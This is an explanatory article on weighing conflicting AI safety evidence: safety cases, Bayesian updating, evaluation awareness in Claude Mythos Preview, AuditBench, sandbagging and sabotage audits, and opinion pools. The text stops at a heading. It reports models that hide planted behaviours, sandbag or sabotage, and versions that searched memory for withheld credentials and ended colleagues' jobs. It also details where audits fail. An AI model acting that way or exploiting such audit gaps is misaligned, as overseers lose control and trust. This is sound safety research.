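# Combining conflicting results from interpretability tools, evaluations and red teams into one AI safety judgment

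## Safety cases, testing tools and how their verdicts conflict

Before AI developers release a model or train it further, they run it through sets of tasks, ask people to attack it, have other AI models question it, and inspect its internal computations. The results often conflict on whether the model is safe. For example, a model may behave well in every staged scenario while a tool that reads its internal state signals a problem. The developer then has to combine the results into one judgment and determine how much confidence it deserves. Statisticians, safety engineers and researchers who study expert judgment developed most of the methods for doing this before modern AI, to solve other problems.

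### The safety case

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, starts from a definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. So an argument for letting a company's own engineers use a model under close monitoring does not cover a release to the public.

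The top claim of a safety case might be that a model will cause no serious harm when engineers use it to write code. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the writers break it down into narrower claims that they can support with evidence. They might argue that the model lacks the skill to do serious damage. If it has the skill, they might argue instead that it has no hidden objective it would act on, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. AISI held that, for 2024 models, arguing that a model lacked the necessary capabilities was enough to rule out the gravest risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Safety cases for stronger models need claims about what the model is disposed to do, which are much harder to establish.

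AISI expects the evidence to be a mix of experiments, mathematical arguments, facts about the company and its deployment plans, and "negative evidence", such as a capable team's failure to break a safeguard. To support negative evidence, someone has to show that the people searching were good at it and had reason to try hard, because finding nothing proves very little if the search would have missed the problem anyway.

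### What the tools take in and what they report

A source is any tool, test or human expert that gives a verdict on a claim. Black-box sources use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers a language model computes from text as it generates a reply.

Behavioural evaluations are the simplest black-box source of evidence. They give a model a prepared set of tasks and measure how often it does something of interest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its models coding problems that have no solution and measures how often they cheat. In red teaming, people use whatever approach they like to provoke bad behaviour or defeat a safeguard, and report what they managed to do. In an automated audit, AI does much of that work. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the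 user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's version runs about 2,300 investigations per model from some 1,150 scenario descriptions, and scores each on several dozen dimensions.

An activation probe scores a model's activations for one concept chosen in advance. To build a probe for whether a model thinks it is being tested, Anthropic's researchers generated prompts that described the same situations with and without the framing of a test, then computed the average difference between the two sets of activations. The probe measures how strongly that difference shows up in a new activation.

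A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features without anyone choosing the concepts in advance, and represents each activation as a combination of a few features. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The dictionary can have gaps that nobody predicts.

Natural-language readouts describe each activation in a few short paragraphs of English, without using a feature dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Training does not directly reward truth, and some readouts contain invented details.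 For a passage on Korean historical records, one readout named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The researchers found that a readout's theme was more reliable than its details, and that a statement was more reliable when it recurred in readouts from neighbouring points in the input text.

### Prior, odds, likelihood ratio and calibration

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a certain flaw. The prior probability, which is the probability before any test that a model picked at random has the flaw, is 10%. Odds express the same probability as the ratio of models with the flaw to models without it, here 1 to 9.

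Now suppose a test flags 80% of the flawed models, its hit rate, and 10% of the sound ones, its false-alarm rate. A flag is then eight times as probable from a flawed model as from a sound one, and this factor of eight is the likelihood ratio of the flag. The rule for updating, known as Bayes' rule, is a multiplication:

odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts these odds to a probability of 8/17, or 47%. Counting the models gives the same result. The test flags 80 flawed models and 90 sound ones, so 80 of the 170 flagged models, or 47%, are flawed.

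People tend to forget that a clean verdict also has a likelihood ratio. The test passes 20% of flawed models and 90% of sound ones, so the ratio is 20/90, or 0.22, and a clean verdict lowers the probability of the flaw from 10% to 2.4%. A ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. In this population, an assessor who gives each flagged model a 47% chance of being flawed is calibrated, while one who mistakes the 80% hit rate for that chance is badly overconfident. An uncalibrated score can still be useful for ranking models if flawed ones reliably score higher than sound ones, even though a score of 20% does not mean a 20% chance of being flawed.

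### Three kinds of conflict

In the philosophy of science, *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) divides conflicting evidence into two kinds. Evidence is inconsistent when one method supports a hypothesis and another supports its negation. It is incongruous when the results come in different "languages", so that we need further assumptions to tell whether they conflict. The paper's main example is the spread of influenza. Clinicians argued from experience with patients that it spreads by contact, while other scientists argued from mathematical models and animal experiments that it spreads through the air. For AI tests, it helps to divide inconsistency further, since many direct contradictions between tools arise simply because one tool is weaker than another.

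Many apparent conflicts arise because the results bear on different questions. In April 2026 Anthropic described its new model Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, and in the same passage as probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. The two verdicts are compatible because the first rests on tests of how the model tends to behave, while the second rests on its greater skill and the wider powers that staff gave it. An assessor can resolve this sort of conflict by writing down which supporting claim each result bears on.

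Other conflicts arise when tools used to check for the same problem differ in sensitivity. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview inside coding tools, it ran about a dozen kinds of test over 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Monitoring of later internal use found a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Some versions searched a computer's process memory for credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and one ended many colleagues' evaluation jobs when a researcher had asked it to end only one. Anthropic judged these to be reckless attempts to finish a task, not signs of a hidden goal, so they did not refute the finding about goals. But the 24-hour tests had low sensitivity to recklessness, because the investigator model struggled to simulate very long sessions and rare behaviour shows up only in a large number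 of transcripts. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 system card, reproduces a list of seven gaps in the company's automated audit, which still includes very long sessions.

Two tools with opposite verdicts truly contradict each other only if they address the same question about the same model under the same conditions, and both are accurate enough that their disagreement is surprising whichever of them is right. Suppose two tools each have a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and err independently. The chance that a given tool flags the model and the other passes it is about 1%, whether the model is flawed or sound. An assessor who sees this result should first doubt the stated error rates.

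More testing does not always resolve conflicting results. *Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) attributes such conflicts to three causes: one-off mistakes such as a mistyped number, random noise, and systematic bias. Repetition averages out noise but does not remove bias, which the paper argues is the usual cause when a conflict persists. One of its examples is the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar. Many other laboratories then looked and found nothing. Neither side could prove that its apparatus worked without already knowing the right answer, which was what they disagreed about. The question stayed open until a different kind of instrument detected a wave in 2015. Two tools that read activations can reach the same deadlock, since nobody has an independent record of what a model's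 activations encode. The paper recommends tracing each result back through every step between the conclusion and the raw data to find where they diverge.

Stegenga argued that scientists have no systematic way to combine different kinds of evidence, so having many methods is "worse than useless" when the methods disagree. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) responds by drawing on clinical research to defend comparing methods. For a yes-or-no claim about a model, likelihood ratios partly answer Stegenga's objection, because they put a red team's report and a probe's score on one scale. But this requires knowing each method's hit rate and false-alarm rate, so his objection still holds when those rates are unknown.

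### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

All three kinds of conflict appear in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report of test results that Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. They concern evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. An audit that finds no problems is good evidence about real use only if the model would behave the same way without that recognition.

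Based on natural-language readouts, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Researchers first removed transcripts whose scenario or instructions openly mentioned evaluation. They then took a readout at the start of each of the model's turns and had a grader check it for signs that the model took the conversation for a test. A separate check looked for such signs in the model's text. Researchers found no sign of awareness in the readout or the text in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, mostly without any mention in the text.

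The gap between 7.6% and 29% comes from the unit of counting, since one suspicious turn is enough to mark a whole conversation. Unspoken awareness was absent from 71.3% of conversations and present in the other 28.7%, which is almost certainly the source of the 29% headline figure. A majority of investigations, each of which can contain dozens of conversations, showed some unspoken awareness, though Anthropic suspects that closing "debrief" exchanges inflate that number. An assessor using the result has to decide whether the safety claim is about turns, conversations or investigations, because the choice would greatly change how much to discount the audit's results.

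The audit measured whether the model misbehaved, and the readouts measured whether it suspected a test, so a good audit score and a 29% rate of suspicion do not contradict each other. But the suspicion may make the good score less reliable. To find out how much, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested in an earlier version of the model and ran the audit again. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator rose modestly, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This suggests that the audit is less reliable as a guide to misuse than as a guide to hidden goals. Anthropic concluded that the 29% rate was low enough, together with its other evidence, for it to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in edge cases.

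The readouts were more sensitive to awareness than the model's own text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of web notes on the card, reports signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns: 6.5% only in "internal activations", 0.8% only in the text, and 0.3% in both.

If those values are right, the readouts showed several times more awareness than the text did, but still missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model wrote about a test. Outside testers found a similar gap by other means. In their unprompted tests, an early version of the model mentioned the possibility of a test 12% of the time, but it was right 78% of the time when asked to pick out real deployment data from close imitations.

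Two white-box tools came closest to truly contradicting each other. The activation probe and the readouts both used the same model's activations to look for evaluation awareness, yet their results correlated only weakly. Anthropic called the probe somewhat noisy and put more trust in transcripts that both methods flagged. That is sensible for choosing examples, but it does not establish how often the model was aware of being evaluated. A control helps a little more with that question. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work by Anthropic's staff, the readouts flagged seven, or roughly 0.3%. The readouts therefore rarely flag ordinary work, although Anthropic warns that false alarms may be more common in tense, high-stakes conversations like those in the audit.

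Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same question in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They took readouts at 50 random points in each response and counted a transcript as aware if any readout showed awareness of being tested. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never said it was being tested, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% on real conversations from claude.ai.

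The exception was a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. There, the readouts showed less awareness than the model's own text, apparently because 50 points are a small sample of a response thousands of words long. The researchers therefore do not treat their rates as calibrated, but the rates did move in the right direction. They rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being in a test, and fell or stayed level when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. So the readouts can support a claim that one test looks more artificial to the model than another, but not that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, again described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalized.

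### An invented example with four sources

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to know whether a new model has a hidden objective that it would act on. Before testing, the developer puts the probability at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A behavioural audit and a red team then find nothing, but an activation probe and an activation readout both flag the model.

| Source | Verdict | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of the verdict | Probability of a hidden objective after this verdict alone |
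|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | clean | 60% | 5% | 40/95 = 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Red team | clean | 50% | 10% | 50/90 = 0.56 | 2.8% |
| Activation probe | flag | 80% | 20% | 80/20 = 4 | 17.4% |
| Activation readout | flag | 40% | 10% | 40/10 = 4 | 17.4% |

The audit passes 40% of models that have a hidden objective and 95% of those that have none, so a clean verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/19 by 0.42 gives odds of about 0.022, or a probability of 2.2%. The probe's result has a likelihood ratio of 4, which gives odds of 4/19, or a probability of 4/23 (17.4%).

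A flag from the probe is as strong as evidence as a flag from the readout, because the probe catches twice as many flawed models but also raises twice as many false alarms. Clean results would have differed in strength. A clean probe result would have had a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 0.25, and a clean readout result one of 60/90, or 0.67, which is very weak evidence. Even after one flag, the probability that the model has no hidden objective is about 83%, because the developer initially thought a hidden objective unlikely.

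All four error rates refer to the same claim, so this is a conflict of sensitivity, and such conflicts are common with sources this fallible. If the four sources erred independently, which real tools often do not, they would not all agree on 88% of models that have a hidden objective and 38% of models that have none. The developer has four probabilities between 2.2% and 17.4%, and the overall probability depends on the formula used to combine them.

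## How much one tool's verdict is worth

The developer in the invented example knows the hit rate and false-alarm rate of every source, and these two numbers determine the likelihood ratio of each verdict. For a real tool, testers have to measure these rates on models whose flaws they already know. There is rarely an agreed account of what is wrong with a naturally flawed model, so researchers create models with known flaws.

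### Counting hits and false alarms

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring one country's interests. To measure a tool, they build a set of model organisms and a set of controls, which go through similar training without the flaw. They decide in advance what will count as a flag. They also hide from the tool's operator which models are which, because an investigator who knows that a model has a flaw can keep looking until they find something. Then they run the tool on all the models. The share of model organisms it flags is its estimated hit rate, and the share of controls it flags is its estimated false-alarm rate.

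These sets are usually small, so the estimates are rough. Suppose the activation probe in the invented example got its 80% hit rate from a test on 14 model organisms, of which it flagged 11, or 79%. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the hit rate p at which 11 or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time:

364p¹¹(1 − p)³ + 91p¹²(1 − p)² + 14p¹³(1 − p) + p¹⁴ = 0.025

The solution, about 0.49, is the lower end of the interval. The upper end, at which 11 or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time, is about 0.95. So the test cannot distinguish a probe that misses half of all flawed models from one that misses one in twenty. Narrowing the interval to between 75% and 85% would take about 250 model organisms.

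When the probe flags a model, uncertainty about its false-alarm rate can matter even more than uncertainty about its hit rate. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 20%, a hit rate anywhere between 49% and 95% puts the probability of a hidden objective after a flag between 11% and 20%. Suppose instead that the hit rate is exactly 80% and the false-alarm rate is estimated from ten clean controls, two of which the probe flagged. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate then runs from 2.5% to 56%, so the probability after a flag could be anywhere from 7% to 63%.

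A tool that raises no false alarms on 14 clean controls can still have a substantial false-alarm rate. A tool with a true rate of 19% would pass all 14 about 5% of the time. If its hit rate were 80%, its flags would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4, whereas the observed false-alarm rate of zero implies an infinite ratio.

The same arithmetic applies to a long run of clean transcripts from one model. If n independent trials find no sabotage, a rate above roughly 3/n is implausible, because it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. An audit that finds no sabotage in 2,300 investigations is therefore good evidence against a rate above about one in 770 for investigations of that kind. A model that sabotages one task in 10,000 would still pass the whole audit 79% of the time, and could then sabotage about 100 tasks in a million. The calculation also assumes that the judge notices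 every case and that the scenarios resemble real use. If the model sabotages only in situations that the audit never creates, more investigations of the same kind will not reveal it.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest published test of this kind for hidden behaviours. The team trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are easy to see. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives purely positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another inserts messages about AI welfare when the context suggests it is generating training data.

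Each behaviour has four models because the researchers used two methods to plant it and two to train the model to hide it. They planted it using either transcripts that showed the model behaving that way or 40,000 synthetic documents that described it doing so. To teach the model not to confess, they either trained it to imitate good denials or used KTO, which also penalised confessions and produced models that were better at hiding the behaviour.

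The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens of its own text, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

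| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
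| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format, where its training to keep the secret may have less effect. This technique did not help the investigator until a second model generated up to 100 varied openings at a time. Honesty steering changes the target's activations by adding a pattern that the researchers computed from the difference between an honest and a deceptive reply. The investigator did worse with steering than with chat alone.

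The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker secrecy training. They lowered it by three to four points on models trained with KTO.

Petri also did slightly worse overall than plain chat, but it did better on some behaviours. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on a model that defers to users who are wrong, while plain chat succeeded in 17. On a model that withholds information to protect animals, Petri succeeded in 37 runs and plain chat in 60. A team that kept only plain chat because of its better average would miss the deference in most runs. These results are good evidence that the two methods complement each other, although Petri was using its default scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage, which were not designed to find these 14 behaviours.

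Each configuration's average comes from 896 runs, which makes it look more precise than it is for predicting results on a new flaw. Repeating an investigation 16 times gives a good estimate for that model, but the benchmark contains only 14 behaviours, so the uncertainty for a fifteenth is closer to that of the 14-case calculation. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those models in the published rates, which may inflate the rates slightly.

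### From a tool's output to a conclusion

A tool can reveal the right clue without leading the investigator to the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts show several causes.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When it could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway. The helper models raised success largely by doing this work for the agent.

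Some tools drew agents away from better leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents followed up on these false confessions.

The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheats at impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features in it related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries plainly described another model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent took this for sycophancy.

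So a measured hit rate describes a tool and its operator together. A developer who replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 with a stronger investigator, or with a patient human, cannot assume the old rate still applies. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### False alarms and clean controls

AuditBench measures how often an agent finds a planted behaviour, but it can't show how often the same agent would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. Every target has a planted behaviour, and the agent must make ten guesses, with no penalty for nine wrong ones if the tenth is right. Without a false-alarm rate, a success rate of 58% does not give a likelihood ratio. If the agent would also flag 58% of harmless models, its flags would not be evidence of a problem.

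A test at AISI produced more false alarms than correct detections. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three benign ones, some with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers. It caught one, missed the other and flagged all three benign models. Later, when it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

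The first result shows that strange behaviour is easy to mistake for guilty behaviour, which a test without controls would never reveal. The hit rate was 50% and the false-alarm rate was 100%, which, taken literally, would make a flag evidence that a model is innocent. But these rates are unreliable. Taylor and colleagues warn that the ten models in their practice and final games are too few to estimate detection rates, and the first team was allowed to design the benign models to cause false alarms.

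Controls may also be less reliable than their makers believe. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that measures how often a chosen behaviour appears across automatically generated scenarios. Anthropic reported that the tool separated its ordinary Claude models from versions instructed to behave oddly for nine out of ten oddities. The exception was self-promotion. Researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so the tool was right not to separate them.

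### A blind audit of three saboteurs

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested a version of the company's own pre-release audit (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three versions of an internal Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two benign versions as controls. The saboteurs were "overt" in that the researchers had not trained them to evade an audit.

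An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models from some 700 scenario descriptions. A researcher who did similar work on real releases then had two hours to judge the models without knowing which was which. He got all five right, giving the saboteurs a probability above 97% of trying to sabotage the company and the benign models one below 50%.

The automated auditor did much worse without the researcher. Its summary report and average scores exposed only the most flagrant of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the scores were averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which contained unrelated erratic behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which can be more informative than the average when sabotage is rare.

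The result is encouraging for flagrant sabotage, but five models are too few to estimate error rates precisely. An audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags three quarters of benign models would still clear both controls about 6% of the time.

The test was easier than a real audit might be, partly because the saboteurs also did damage in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. But even the benign versions misbehaved more than the Claude models that customers use, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, average scores alone would have exposed all three. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They do not extend this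 conclusion to a model that works slightly below its best in ways that look like honest mistakes, or to one that recognises the audit and behaves well until it is over.

### How the training recipe changes the hit rate

In AuditBench, the way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and then given the weaker secrecy training. They succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on transcripts and then given the stronger secrecy training, KTO. On that hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat.

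The best tool, text completion with a helper model, had the same split in its results. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two groups trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so its average on the models trained on transcripts must have been about 31%. It makes sense that a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will produce similar text when asked to continue a document. But when a flaw arises by accident, the training data would seldom include such documents.

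AuditBench did not make the four versions of a behaviour equally strong, so part of the difference could come from how visibly each model misbehaved. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) largely controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training recipes and adjusted each so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They then used four white-box tools to look for the quirks.

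Success still varied widely with the recipe, and the recipe that made one quirk easiest to detect often didn't do so for another. The most realistic recipe mixed the quirk into the data for one stage of the base model's original training, instead of adding it afterwards. This recipe usually produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for two of the tools, activation steering and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The researchers also trained "student" models only on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the students, though the students showed it about as often.

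Random variation in the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the recipe caused the drop. But all the models were small and their quirks were benign, so the drop may not be the same size in a large model with a hidden objective.

Planting a flaw can also cause other faults in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that faulty data had taught their KTO models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message, which happened in 20.3% of sampled transcripts. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

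*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) tested whether such damage affects what tools find. It compared model organisms with the models they came from on general knowledge, quality of conversation, and how natural their reasoning and activations looked. In one public collection, the model organisms kept only 86% of the original models' conversation score. Retraining them by a gentler method reversed most of the loss. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next words, improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most.

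They then made their own models with biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. The race biases were the easiest to find and the age biases the hardest. Among models with a race bias, the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more of the bias in those that had kept more medical skill. Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that conversed better. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the race biases, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age biases.

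Szablewski and colleagues found that planting a quirk more realistically usually made it harder to read. But Wang and colleagues found, using the logit lens on some of the same submarine, cake and food models, that a more intact model could be easier to read. These results are compatible, because the first concerns how the quirk was planted and the second concerns what else the training damaged. Together they rule out a simple correction, such as cutting every hit rate by a third for lack of realism. Wang and colleagues' evidence is only correlational, so repairing a damaged model organism might not by itself change what the tools find.

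### Interpretability tools on natural behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real user prompts rather than planting flaws. They then ran counterfactual experiments, changing something in the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour changed too.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function named randomNum, with parameters called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The misleading names had caused the error, and anyone can check this by repeating the experiment.

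The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a specific edit would change a specific behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three white-box tools: an activation oracle, natural-language readouts or a sparse autoencoder.

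None of the tools improved the predictions. The score was the chance that a random true claim received a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with the oracle, 0.808 with the readouts and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. Results were similar for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did markedly worse with two of the tools, and its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the readouts.

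The tools changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims. Their readouts mostly pushed it towards answering that an edit would make no difference, which raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%. The readouts usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

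In one of the study's side results, a judge model found readouts that supported the claim in 47% of true cases and 30% of false ones. By itself, such a readout has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But adding this information to the prediction from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001, because the transcript already contained nearly everything useful in the readouts. So a tool can pass a test on its own and still add almost nothing to the evidence an assessor has.

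Karvonen and colleagues interpret their result cautiously because the behaviours they tested were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A more sophisticated behaviour, like deceiving a grader, might have a clearer internal representation. They also tested explanations of what caused a behaviour, whereas the same tools are often used in system cards to investigate what a model believed or whether it suspected it was being tested. They still value the tools for evidence about internal states that no other method provides. But they point out that a statement such as "the model thought it had permission" is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without that belief, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" and reporting what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

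The study matters here mainly because all three kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests on planted flaws. It did not measure how often the tools detect hidden objectives, which a tool might detect even if it cannot explain a coding error.

### Whether the rates carry over to natural flaws

A plausible reason for the difference is that training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave traces of it in activations even in unrelated contexts. If researchers train a model to guard a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active even though nothing in the conversation mentions it. The natural behaviours in the August study had ordinary causes already in the prompt, so there was no unexplained concept to find.

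The evidence suggests that tools that read activations detect flaws in the usual model organisms more often than they would detect natural ones. Black-box tools are harder to judge, because planted flaws could in some ways be harder for them to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag need not reason about it in writing, whereas a model that came to sandbag by itself might reveal its plan. AuditBench's models were also specifically trained not to confess, which may or may not be true of a model with a natural flaw.

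The tests are still worth running, because if a tool cannot find flattery in a model built to flatter, there is little reason to trust it when it reports no subtler faults. But even ranking the tools requires testing them on models trained with several different recipes, since the ranking changes from one recipe to another. Measuring the reliability of a tool's verdicts directly would require many models whose flaws arose naturally and later became known. Developers could slowly collect such cases from incidents discovered after a model enters use, provided they had recorded each tool's verdict beforehand.

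Until then, an assessor can test how much the answer changes with lower hit rates. Halving them is a reasonable test, since the drop between AuditBench's easiest and hardest groups was slightly more than half, as was the drop from original models to students. If the developer in the invented example halves all four hit rates and keeps the false-alarm rates, each verdict moves the probability of a hidden objective less far from the initial 5%. The likelihood ratio of each flag falls from 4 to 2, so the probability after one flag falls from 17.4% to 9.5%. The probability rises from 2.2% to 3.7% after a clean audit alone, and from 2.8% to 4.2% after a clean red-team result alone.

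## Formulas for pooling probabilities

In the invented example, the developer has four probabilities that the new model has a hidden objective: 2.2% after the clean audit, 2.8% after the clean red team, and 17.4% after each of the two flags. An opinion pool is a formula that turns such a list into one probability. Statisticians had proposed many pools by the 1980s, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies them and provides an annotated bibliography. The three main pools are linear, logarithmic and multiplicative, which give 9.9%, 6.8% and 16.5% respectively on the developer's list. The results differ because each pool suits a different relation between the sources' evidence.

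### The linear pool

The linear pool is a weighted average. Source i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, the developer gets (2.17 + 2.84 + 17.39 + 17.39)/4, or 9.9%. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), averaging is typically the method of choice. The next section covers how to choose unequal weights.

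If exactly one source is right and nobody knows which, the average has a clear meaning, because each source's weight is the chance that it is the right one. An average can also be a fair summary of what a panel thinks. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend averaging on this procedural ground but deny that it makes the best use of the panel's evidence.

The linear pool also has a Bayesian justification. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) studied how a decision maker should respond to several experts' probabilities. If she has specified only the average probabilities she expects to hear, and wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition, Bayes' rule gives her a linear pool that includes her own prior as one of the terms. So the formula suits someone who knows very little about her sources, and a developer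 who has measured hit rates and false-alarm rates knows much more.

### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities given to each possible state of the world, then rescales these means so that they add up to 1. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. The developer's four probabilities of a hidden objective have a geometric mean of 6.57%, and the four probabilities of no hidden objective have a geometric mean of 89.74%. These add up to 96.31%, so the pooled probability of a hidden objective is 6.57/96.31, or 6.8%.

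For a yes-or-no claim, the same calculation is shorter in odds:

pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂ × … × (oddsₙ)^wₙ

Each source's odds are the prior odds of 1/19 times a likelihood ratio. The geometric mean of the ratios 0.42, 0.56, 4 and 4 is 1.39, so the pooled odds are 1.39/19. By averaging this way, the developer in effect treats the four verdicts as estimates of the strength of a single body of evidence. That is reasonable for a committee whose members have all read the same evidence.

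### The multiplicative pool

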